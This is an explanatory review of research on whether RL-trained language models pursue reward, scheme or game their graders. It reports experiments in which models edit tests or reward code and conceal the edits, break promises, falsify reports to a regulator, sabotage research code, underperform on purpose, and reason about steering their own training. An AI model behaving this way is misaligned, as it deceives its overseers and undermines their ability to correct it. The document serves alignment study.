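Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become a system's main motive only if it formed early in reinforcement learning, before other aims took that role, but that a system would not yet know what reward is at that stage. He compared this to the way people come to love their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

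This argument fails for language models, which are trained on text about rewards, graders and unit tests before reinforcement learning begins. A model might write "the tests probably check only small inputs" in its first batch of answers. If that answer scores well, the update makes such reasoning more likely. Reward-seeking can therefore grow under Turner's own account of reinforcement, as he now accepts.

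He gives two further reasons for thinking it more likely than he did in 2022 that trained systems will pursue reward. Models are trained on many stories in which clever AIs pursue reward, and may act out the stereotype once they regard themselves as clever AIs. It also now seems easy to him to make a language model put reward first, perhaps just by telling it to.

Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer, and he has published conditions that would prove him wrong. Given a clear choice, a system would have to prefer reward without task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without having been instructed to do so or trained on examples of doing so. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. This last condition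 makes the prediction harder to disprove than it would be under the original definition of a reward optimizer, which requires only the preference.

### Gaming a specification and pursuing reward

Turner distinguishes two behaviours that are both commonly called "reward hacking". One is specification gaming, as when a model hard-codes the expected outputs of a few tests. The other is pursuing the reward signal itself, as when a model rewrites the grader so that it always returns the maximum. Turner holds that nearly all the reward hacking observed so far is specification gaming, which his essay was not about.

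This is a fair defence of the essay, but specification gaming is a kind of behaviour and reward-seeking is a possible reason for it, so one action can involve both. One model might store the outputs out of habit, because similar shortcuts worked in training, while another might do it because it has worked out what the grader will check. Only the second is reward-seeking, but if it never touches the grader's code, its behaviour looks the same as the first model's.

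Turner agrees that a system could pursue reward without tampering, and says that researchers cannot yet reliably test why a system acted as it did. A model may write in its reasoning that it should do something "to get higher reward", but this doesn't establish why it acted. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating texts about AI, treating reward as a step towards another goal, or wanting reward for its own sake.

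### Why pursuing reward could earn more of it

A policy that chooses whatever it predicts the grader will reward can outscore one that tries to do the task. Suppose 10 of 100 programming problems have faulty tests that reject correct programs. A model that always writes correct programs passes 90. A model that writes correct programs for those 90, but works out what the faulty tests will accept for the other 10 and submits that, passes all 100.

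Writing correct programs and predicting the grader earn the same reward on the 90 sound problems, so training on them favours neither. Suppose that 8 of the model's 16 answers to a faulty problem match the mistaken tests and the other 8 are correct programs. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so GRPO gives the matching answers an advantage of +1 and the correct programs −1. Even a few bad tests can therefore push the model steadily towards predicting the grader.

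Turner replies that a higher score gives a reason for training to favour a policy but does not explain how training would find it. A game might award a million points for a sequence of 300 precise moves, and a player could train for years without ever making them. That is true, but a model encounters bad tests in ordinary training and only has to produce an answer that fits one.

Training can create new abilities as well as strengthen existing ones. A language model starts as random numbers and comes to grasp what words mean because this helps it predict text. *Without specific countermeasures*, an essay on how AI could come to take over, describes a model as playing the training game if it does what scores well, whatever its designers intended. The essay argues that anyone who expects a powerful model not to do this is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently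 falls short, and that nobody should rely on such a claim until many predictions of this kind have succeeded.

The reply is strongest when a grader makes mistakes that a model can predict. Even then, training might strengthen something narrower than a desire for reward, such as a habit of trusting a problem's examples over its description.

Another reply is that a network trained by policy gradients might model its environment and plan, even though the update rule does neither. In a task with two levers, one pays out on 80% of pulls and the other on 20%. A learner has been pulling the better lever, and there is a 1 in 500 chance that somebody has just swapped them. A failed pull is four times as likely on the worse lever, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four. The odds start at 1 to 499 and reach 256 to 499 after four failures in a row and 1,024 to 499 after five, so a learner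 that maximises expected reward should switch after the fifth.

A recurrent network that receives its past rewards can learn to behave much like this while its parameters stay fixed. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues compared networks trained across many tasks with ideal learners that update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They found that the networks and the ideal learners behave alike and have similar computational structures.

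So a training method that does no planning can produce a system that acts to maximise reward, and Turner's focus on policy-gradient methods does not rule this out. But these networks receive reward as an input and need it to tell the levers apart, which is not usually true of language models. The lever task also cannot distinguish an agent whose goal is reward from one whose goal is to find the better lever.

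### Patterns that get themselves selected

The *behavioural selection model*, published in December 2025, puts these arguments into one framework. It treats a network as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence the network's actions. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would greatly change those actions. Patterns gain influence when the behaviour they cause gets them selected.

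The model represents this as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a system that writes code, with a reward that combines test results and a score from a reward model, the main path is:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence after training → long-term effects

One judges a pattern by working out which actions it would favour in training, then tracing how much those actions increase the pattern's influence. A pattern that *seeks* something favours actions it predicts will bring that thing about. The term describes behaviour and doesn't require the network to have a separate part that holds a goal.

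Whether a pattern gains influence can depend on what the system is able to do. Suppose a pattern steers the system toward a high number in the log file where the program records rewards. The reward determines that number, but the number does not affect the update. If the system can raise the number only by passing tests, it will pass them and the pattern will gain influence. If the system can edit the file directly, it may do that instead, and the pattern will gain none.

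Fitness-seekers are one of three families of motives that can do equally well in this model. They aim at influence after training, or at something that leads to it almost directly, such as reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seekers are only one kind of fitness-seeker, and not an especially likely one. Some systems might care about the reward for the whole episode, and others only about the return that reinforces their current action. The two usually behave the same way when the only reward comes at the end of the episode.

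A third kind of fitness-seeker, an influence-seeker, wants to shape what the system does after training and will give up reward to do so. Redwood Research's "honest test" could distinguish influence-seekers from reward-seekers. In this test, developers truthfully offer a system control over its own training in an isolated setting and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker that believes the offer should accept, even if the developers will then not deploy it, while an influence-seeker should decline. If developers keep training systems that fail the test until they pass, they may replace reward-seekers with influence-seekers, or just teach reward-seekers not to believe the offers.

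*Schemers* want influence because it serves some further end. One example is the agent that goes to corner A until training can no longer change it. Many long-term goals would lead to this behaviour, which could make schemers likely as a group. But we can't infer much from the number of possible goals without also knowing how easily training produces them. Schemers also need an extra step of reasoning from the goal to the reward. If that step never changes what they do in training, it may disappear, leaving a system that just seeks reward.

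The remaining family consists of mixtures of narrower motives. One part of a system might try to pass tests when writing code, while another tries to sound agreeable in conversation. If developers use only a few kinds of grader, a handful of such motives may earn as much reward as any single goal. Mixtures should do worse on unfamiliar training tasks, where none of the existing motives fits but the system can still work out what the grader rewards.

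Since all three families can earn the maximum reward, something else must determine which one emerges. One candidate is how common each motive is at the start. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows this in a system with three motives. Suppose well-intentioned reasoning produces 20% of the system's attempts and badly intentioned reasoning produces 10%, and both earn a reward of 1. Ineffective reasoning produces the other 70% and earns 0.

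The average reward is 0.3. Under the policy gradient, the number that controls each motive's probability changes by that probability times the difference between the motive's reward and the average. The change is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for the well-intentioned motive and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for the badly intentioned one. The more common motive grows faster, although both earn the same reward. If training follows the exact gradient until ineffective reasoning falls to 1%, the well-intentioned motive ends up at about 92% and the badly intentioned one at about 7%, so a lead of 2 to 1 has become roughly 14 to 1. If the two motives' starting shares had been swapped, the system would have earned exactly the same rewards throughout training, but it would behave very differently wherever the two motives favour different actions.

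A good start offers less protection when the motives earn different amounts of reward. Geodesic also considers a system that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but has a cheat that always works. If cheating is rare enough at first, the system learns to solve tasks honestly. However, in the version that follows the exact gradient, cheating always becomes dominant with enough further training.

The behavioural selection model leaves out *reflection*, which may be its most serious omission. A capable system might think about its own motives, notice that they conflict and settle on something that never earned it reward. People do this when they give up a religion or an ambition they grew up with. The model's author has since agreed that reflection might be the main influence on what advanced AI systems want. Ideas could also spread between copies of a system through shared notes, without changing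 its parameters.

The order of events in training can matter too. If a system is penalised for a trick early on, it may never try a subtler version that would have worked. The model is therefore more useful for listing the motives that training could support than for predicting which ones a system will have.

### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a small mathematical model to ask when reasoning about reward would take over. It divides a system's attempts at a task into those that involve such reasoning and those that do not. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, the expected reward is

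R = p·s + (1 − p)·l

Here s is the average reward of reward-seeking attempts, and l is the average reward of other attempts. The letter l stands for *local skill*, because this reward comes from habits that suit one environment and may not help in another. If the probability p that an attempt is reward-seeking is 0.01, s is 0.6 and l is 0.3, the expected reward is 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.303.

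Each of the three quantities stays between 0 and 1, so the model controls each with an unbounded number and lets training change that number. If p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and likewise for s and l, the gradients are:

- for the share of reward-seeking attempts, p(1 − p)(s − l)
- for the skill of reward-seeking attempts, p·s(1 − s)
- for local skill, (1 − p)·l(1 − l)

The share of reward-seeking attempts grows as long as they do better than the others. But each skill improves only through practice, and at the start 99% of the practice goes to local skill, so in a single environment local skill improves almost 90 times as fast as reward-seeking skill. When local skill overtakes reward-seeking skill, reward-seeking still makes up about 1% of attempts, and its share falls from then on.

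Suppose there are 1,000 such environments. Thinking about the grader in one task makes the system more likely to do so in others, and better at it, while local skills do not transfer at all. If a tenth of each environment's reward-seeking updates carries over to every other environment, the reward-seeking updates in each are 1 + 999 × 0.1, or about 101, times as large as they would be from that environment alone.

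| Initial rate of change in each environment | One environment | 1,000 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reward-seeking attempts | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| Skill of reward-seeking attempts | 0.002 | 0.24 |
| Local skill | 0.21 | 0.21 |

With these numbers, reward-seeking takes over almost completely while local skill is still around 0.5. If reward-seeking were ten times rarer at the start, it would need about ten times as many environments to have the same initial speed. *Physics of RL* likewise finds that the number of environments needed rises as the starting share falls, and that the relation is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. It finds a similar pattern in simulations where the environments differ from one another.

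These results depend on strong assumptions. Reward-seeking must do better than local habits at first, or at least improve much faster, and it must transfer at least as well. The model treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, adds up transfer from different environments, and trains on all of them at once. It also assumes that both approaches could eventually become perfect and that getting better at one does not help with the other. The last assumption is unrealistic, because a system that has guessed what a grader will reward still has to write the program. *Physics of RL* notes that if local skill also helped reward-seeking attempts, reward-seeking would win more easily.

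A reader of *Physics of RL* objected that the model ignores how hard a skill is to acquire. If reward-seeking is useful only when added to local skill, it may not be worth learning. Another problem is that the same equations would describe any widely useful habit. Careful arithmetic transfers well between tasks, and working out what the user wants might too. Varied training could favour these as easily as reward-seeking, except where the grader rewards something the user does not want. The model also counts a system as reward-seeking whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, so it gives no basis for predicting which to expect.

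### Reward as evidence of value

In the arguments so far, reward either shapes a system without mattering to it or is what the system wants. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) describes another possibility for people and other natural agents. He starts from two requirements in theories of reward. Reward should be simple enough for the brain to produce from birth, and it should be what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve.

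It is hard to find anything that meets both demands. If reward is the signal that food, sex and pain produce, then science and love are only ways of getting more of that signal, and the best possible life would be pressing a button that produces it. Taking over the signal like this is called *wireheading*, and people often resist things that come close to it, such as endless scrolling on a phone. If reward is instead the achievement of goals such as proving a theorem, we need to explain how people acquire these goals, since learning a goal seems to require an earlier target to learn from.

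De Font-Reaulx argues that reward signals are evidence about value, much as light on the retina is evidence about distance. The brain uses the light to estimate how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina. Similarly, a reward signal updates an estimate of what he calls "basic value", which the mind is trying to obtain.

Suppose an apple has a basic value of 5, and eating apples produces signals that average 5, such as 4, 6 and 5. An ordinary learning rule that moves its estimate a little towards each signal will settle around 5. If sweets have a basic value of 1 but always produce a signal of 6, the estimate will settle at 6 and stay wrong. Reflection can then correct it, as when somebody wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less.

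An agent of this kind would have no reason to wirehead. If it knew that a button produced the signal, it would discount the signal, as we discount an optical illusion once we know how it works. Standard reinforcement learning is a special case in which the signal also defines the value.

De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that determines how strongly an agent is motivated. He does not claim that anything in the world corresponds to it. In his example, Kurt tries to maximise holiness, and we can explain what Kurt does even if nothing is holy.

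It is less clear how this applies to a policy-gradient network. An agent can treat reward as evidence only if it has access to the reward and represents something that the reward is evidence about. It can reject misleading evidence only if it evaluates that evidence itself. A gradient update changes the parameters directly, regardless of how the network would have judged the reward. Still, the theory shows that an agent could learn its values from reward and care whether the reward is accurate without wanting the reward itself.

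### Where the predictions differ

All of these systems might earn the same rewards in training, but they behave differently when the reward conflicts with the task or when their beliefs about the grader change.

| What drives the system | It can get full reward by spoiling the task in an honest test | It comes to believe that the grader rewards something users do not want |
|---|---|---|
| Aims formed around the task | Does the task | Keeps serving users |
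| Desire for reward | Spoils the task | Gives the grader what it rewards |
| Desire for influence after training | Does the task if spoiling it would prevent deployment | Follows the grader if this helps it keep its influence |
| A further long-term goal | Does the task if spoiling it would put the goal at risk | Follows the grader if this serves the goal |
| A mixture of narrower motives | Depends on which motive the situation triggers | Changes only if one of the motives responds to information about graders |
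| Belief that reward is evidence of value | Turns the reward down as misleading | Changes only if it trusts the grader as evidence |

These predictions assume that the system believes what the developers tell it. If it suspects a trick, even a pure reward-seeker may decline the offer. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to nearly any mention of reward by reasoning at great length about the situation's real purpose, which made it hard to tell whether it wanted reward for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) instead changes a model's beliefs about the grader through further training and compares how far its behaviour follows them.

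The theories also differ on what makes reward-seeking more or less common. *Physics of RL* predicts that more varied environments can lead a system to seek reward even if it rarely thinks about reward at first. On Turner's view, a system that has already formed strong aims around its tasks should resist this change, especially if it understands what training would do to those aims. In Geodesic's model, where the motives earn equal rewards, the starting mixture of motives determines the outcome. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a model different initial motives and identical training, and comparing them on tasks where those motives call for different actions.

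## Experiments on what trained models pursue

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues showed that a system can learn the wrong aim even when its reward is correct. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles skilfully. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as having learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

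This result reproduces the red-door maze in a real system, and neither Turner nor his critics would be surprised by it. It is weak evidence about whether systems pursue reward, because nothing suggests that the agent represented reward. A simple remedy is to move the coin around during training so that running right no longer earns the reward. This would not work on a model that aims at whatever its grader rewards, because that model would go to the coin wherever it was, and its aim would not change.

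### The same cheating under different instructions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held the reward fixed in a different way. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or through further training on invented documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks whose graders they knew could be exploited. One trick was to end the test program early with the exit code that normally signals success, so that the grader recorded a pass.

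The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about how to hide its goals from its developers. When the researchers had it work on the code for their own project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in tasks that used tools.

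In a technique called *inoculation prompting*, researchers changed a single line of the instructions during training to present exploiting the grader as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the change reduced its misbehaviour elsewhere by 75% to 90%.

A successful cheat earned the same reward under either instruction, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. Turner's account of reinforcement explains it naturally, because a model that cheats with permission may run different computations from one that represents its cheating as breaking the rules. The behavioural selection model is also consistent with the difference, since several motives can produce the same rewarded action.

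The experiment provides less evidence about whether models pursue reward. A grader gives no reward for sabotaging a research project, so a pure reward-seeker would have had no obvious reason to do it. The tendency that spread from the programming tasks seems closer to a general willingness to break rules.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* calls inoculation a partial mitigation and cites Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that common remedies can hide misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks does not always have the effect that Anthropic found. In March 2026, OpenAI reported running some of Anthropic's tests on a version of its o3 model and finding no misaligned behaviour. But that model had rarely succeeded in cheating during the part of its training that OpenAI studied, and the effect seems to depend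 on successful cheating.

### Models trained to please their graders

In two other experiments, researchers tried to encourage the behaviour that the theories disagree about. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that its work looked finished. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the edit. A model that had not been trained on the series never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials.

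So a model that learns gaming can go on to tamper even if it has never seen an example of tampering. But the rate was tiny after a series of tasks designed to encourage it, and a simple habit of editing whatever keeps the model from finishing a task could explain some of the cases. The study gives little reason to expect tampering from ordinary training, which is what Turner's prediction is about.

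A year later, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had much more success in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented articles, memos and transcripts that described these errors as fact. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning, leaving out the other five.

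After the first stage, in which the model read about the errors, it exploited them about as often as the original model did. After the second, it much more often exploited both the 47 errors it had been trained to exploit and the five it had not. If it had learned only 47 separate habits, it should not have exploited the other five any more often than before.

To test this further, Marks and colleagues showed the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered grader error, such as a fondness for blocks of computer code. They then asked about a different article. The trained model tended to exploit the new error in its answer, and did so more often than when the article attributed the same sort of preference to mathematicians or academic reviewers. A merely suggestible model would have responded the same way whoever held the preference. Models that had not been trained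 on the invented documents showed the behaviour much less, so the generalisation depended on both the documents' information about the graders and the rewards for exploiting them.

This shows that a language model can acquire an aim that refers to its grader, though Turner's prediction excludes models trained on examples of that aim. Marks and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could produce the aim without the example answers, although including them ensured that the model tried exploiting errors early on. Even without them, the model had read a detailed account of the grader's errors and was then trained with a grader that had those errors. Most training provides less favourable conditions for acquiring such an aim.

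Marks and colleagues had also trained the model to conceal its aim, and they asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data all succeeded, one of them after a single researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The fourth team, which could only ask the model questions, failed after more than 70 researcher-hours. It found several odd habits but couldn't rule out that each had been trained directly, so again many aims fitted the same behaviour. The training data would have shown that some of the habits weren't trained directly, because it contained no examples of them.

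### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues published a way to test models that nobody had deliberately trained to please a grader. The work was a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The researchers define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their definition is broader than most because they also count a test after training or a monitor during use as a grader.

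Capable models do not readily accept claims in their prompts about what the grader likes, so making such claims is an unreliable way to test for reward-seeking. In one transcript in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a model sided with users over the grader. This looked like loyalty to users, but the model's stated reason was that graders would reward it.

The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, a method called synthetic document finetuning. They began with matters of programming style on which there is no right answer:

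- building a list in one compact expression, called a comprehension, or step by step in a loop
- putting text in single or double quotation marks
- catching errors and carrying on, or letting the program stop

For each pair of options, they trained two copies of the same model. One copy read that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. The other read the reverse. Both then wrote programs, and the researchers compared how often each used comprehensions:

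gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when users prefer them

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is negative for a model that follows users instead of the grader, and 0 for one that ignores both.

The documents need to give two parties opposite preferences. In early experiments the researchers changed only one party's preference at a time, and the results were uninformative. For example, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to help users could follow the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it. Documents that give users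 the opposite preference rule out this assumption.

To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used 4,600 documents for each party's preference, with nearly equal total length. The documents described what people or graders wanted but never showed an AI model acting on it, since a model might simply imitate the example. The fictional European law served as a control, because a model has no particular reason to care about it when writing a short program.

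They also checked the method on models with known aims. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public parameters: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. When the documents set the grader against users, the version trained to please graders had a gap of 81 points. The method worked less well for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. This may have been because of the training rather than the test, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new aim least thoroughly. The trained aims are probably shallow, and detecting them does not guarantee that the method would detect an aim that developed over a long training run.

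### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment used four *checkpoints* of o3, which are copies saved at different points in its training. All four came from reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three matters of style, six pairings of the four parties and two directions per pairing. They tested these copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

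Averaged over all tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between users, leadership and the European law changed comparatively little. This is good evidence that o3 had not simply become more responsive to anyone's wishes. The trend was clear on short programming tasks but mixed on longer, more realistic ones, and the researchers do not know why.

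The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership demands finishing the task by any means. The model then gets a programming task that it can complete only with a forbidden tool. To get the access it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it can finish only by breaking its promise.

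| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second, and the late checkpoint's were about 68 times as high. In a second test, the model could avoid a penalty by falsifying a report to a regulator, and the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

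The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it read any documents, so the set that produced that figure had little effect. The late checkpoint became honest only after reading the other set, in which the grader wanted honesty. On the early checkpoint, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more salient to the model, regardless of who was supposed to value it. This makes the individual percentages hard to interpret, but it can't easily explain the gap between the two sets on the late checkpoint, because both discuss honesty at length.

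In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model kept its word, so it should make the promise and break it. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it does not show how often the model reasoned this way.

These results count against the view that a trained system has only habits that happened to earn reward. Both copies of the late checkpoint had the same reinforcement learning and differed only in the text they were given afterwards. A habit that takes no account of the grader would not have changed so much with that text. The results are also what *Physics of RL* would lead one to expect, but the study did not vary the number of training environments, so it could not test whether variety was the cause.

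These results do not refute Turner's prediction. To do so, a model would have to choose reward over the task and also interfere with the reward signal. In the promise test, finishing the task and satisfying the grader go together, and the model sacrifices honesty. In the style tests, the program works whichever option the model chooses. When a user asked for a random odd number and a stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers, a late checkpoint answered 4, which comes closer to choosing reward over the task. However, this is another selected transcript, and the model did not interfere with the reward signal.

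### Models trained to exploit tests

If the method measures reward-seeking, models that have learned to cheat their graders should show a larger gap. Redwood Research supplied two such models, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Both had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files.

On short tasks where the style in question was the use of comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become more inclined to cheat than Kimi K2.5. Part of the difference could also come from the documents, which described OpenAI's leadership and an OpenAI grader. Both should have little relevance to Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

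The invented documents never mentioned editing test files. A model that had learned only to edit test files would have had no reason to change how it builds lists, so the training seems to have strengthened something more general. Anthropic's experiment had found that cheating in programming tasks can spread to sabotage. In this experiment it spread to deference towards graders, which is much closer to the behaviour that Turner and his critics debate.

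The unmodified model's 33 points show that it favoured the grader even before anyone trained it to cheat. This model is a finished product that anyone can download, rather than a checkpoint from the middle of training.

### Other explanations for the grader's influence

Later checkpoints might be better at absorbing documents, or might write longer chains of reasoning and so have more chances to recall them. Either could widen the gap without any change in the model's aims. The researchers considered these and several other explanations and concluded that none accounts for the change. The gaps between the other parties also changed little, which is further evidence against these explanations, since better learning should have widened those gaps too.

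Another possibility is that the model treats the grader as an expert. One of the invented documents says that graders see comprehensions as a sign of skill in Python. A model that believed this and wanted to write good programs might follow the grader for the same reason that a student follows a style guide. In de Font-Reaulx's terms, it would be using the grader's preferences as evidence of value. Critics also point out that a company's leadership would be unlikely to issue strict policies on quotation marks, so a model could reasonably discount them. The researchers accept that differences between the documents may favour one party, but argue that these can't explain a change between checkpoints given the same documents. This is a good answer, but it doesn't rule out that o3 came to regard graders as better judges of code, though that would be a strange reason to break a promise.

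Training on the documents may also have had side effects, which matter because the conclusions are about the model before that training. The researchers did not compare the models from before and after it broadly on unrelated tasks. They normally trained only one copy for each setting, but in an earlier version of the procedure they repeated one setting five times with a smaller model, and the rates stayed within six percentage points of each other. The five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so the true variation is probably somewhat larger, but it would have to be very much larger to cast doubt on the 78-point gap.

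A small gap would be harder to interpret than a large one. The researchers had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before the method worked reliably, and models often failed to recall the documents in more complicated tasks. If another model showed no gap, it might be indifferent to graders, or it might have failed to recall the invented facts.

The o3 results also come from one training run and checkpoints that had not yet received safety training. They show what reinforcement learning for ability can produce, but the released o3 may have been different. It is an open question whether later safety training removes the tendency or only hides it.

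The test also can't distinguish a model that pursues reward as an end from one that pursues it as a means. A model that wants approval for its own sake and a schemer that wants to avoid modification would both follow the grader as long as they thought it mattered. Either motive would fit the o3 results, as would some mixtures of narrower motives. Redwood Research's honest test could distinguish some of these cases if the model believed the offer.

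### What models write about their graders

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it might show what they pursue. In the March 2026 study *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, OpenAI searched o3's reasoning for *metagaming*, which means reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story the model has been given. For example, a model playing an accountant metagames when it reasons about how somebody will score the role-play.

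Metagaming became more common as o3's reinforcement learning went on, in tests of both its values and its abilities. In the tests of its values, the share of answers in which o3 said that its values seemed to be under test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no tasks of that kind. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

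This agrees with the results from the invented documents, but the reasoning predicted the model's actions poorly. In one test, o3 submitted survey answers in private and then had to give a safety board a copy, which it could falsify to seem less interested in power. It reasoned more about oversight as training continued, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

Some of the reasoning was also hard to understand. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever it treated as its judge, which the researchers noticed only after reading many transcripts by hand. It used "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, for almost anything related to safety or testing. A search for "grader" or "reward" would have missed many of these references.

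A lack of such reasoning is no more conclusive. OpenAI compared the late checkpoint with the o3 it released, which had been through safety training:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a report | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose to avoid restrictions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

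The first row may be a success for safety training, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model came to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing about oversight. In the second test, both metagaming and misaligned actions increased.

Models can act on beliefs about a grader without mentioning them. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that two o3 checkpoints reasoned about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at a grader in 39% to 42%, so at least 7% of the transcripts must contain such an action without the reasoning. The model that Marks and colleagues trained to conceal its aim is a more extreme case.

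Researchers can partly get round this by examining a model's internal activity. The same paper describes a monitor that Anthropic used during the training of Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader, and the model then earned less reward in training. The representation was therefore affecting the model's behaviour, though Anthropic reports that the effects were mostly on habits of style and presentation. This is causal evidence of a kind that written reasoning can't provide, but a model can be influenced by a belief about a grader without wanting the grader's approval.

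### Models that consider how training will change them

A reward-seeker has to think about what earns reward now, but an agent that wants to protect its aims, like the one in Turner's raspberry example, also has to think about how the resulting update would change it. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found reasoning about such updates in GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. While reading transcripts of routine tests in October 2026, they noticed that the model occasionally considered whether a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely in future. They had not tried to provoke this, and the tests did not mention training or future models.

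GLM-5.3 makes the first part of Turner's example more realistic, because a real model can predict an update and take it into account. It doesn't show the second part, that a model would give up a reward it could easily get.

GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but a schemer could use the same reasoning to protect a goal that its developers did not want. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If they are right, reward-seeking might be a stage in which a model learns to predict what the grader will reward, before it starts to reason about how the grader's verdict will affect it. They based this guess on many transcripts of the finished model. Testing it would require checkpoints from GLM-5.3's training, to see which kind of reasoning came first.

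OpenAI has since reported similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. In some cases the model avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and it sometimes asked for its output to be left out of training or to receive a negative reward. In other cases it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead with the behaviour anyway.
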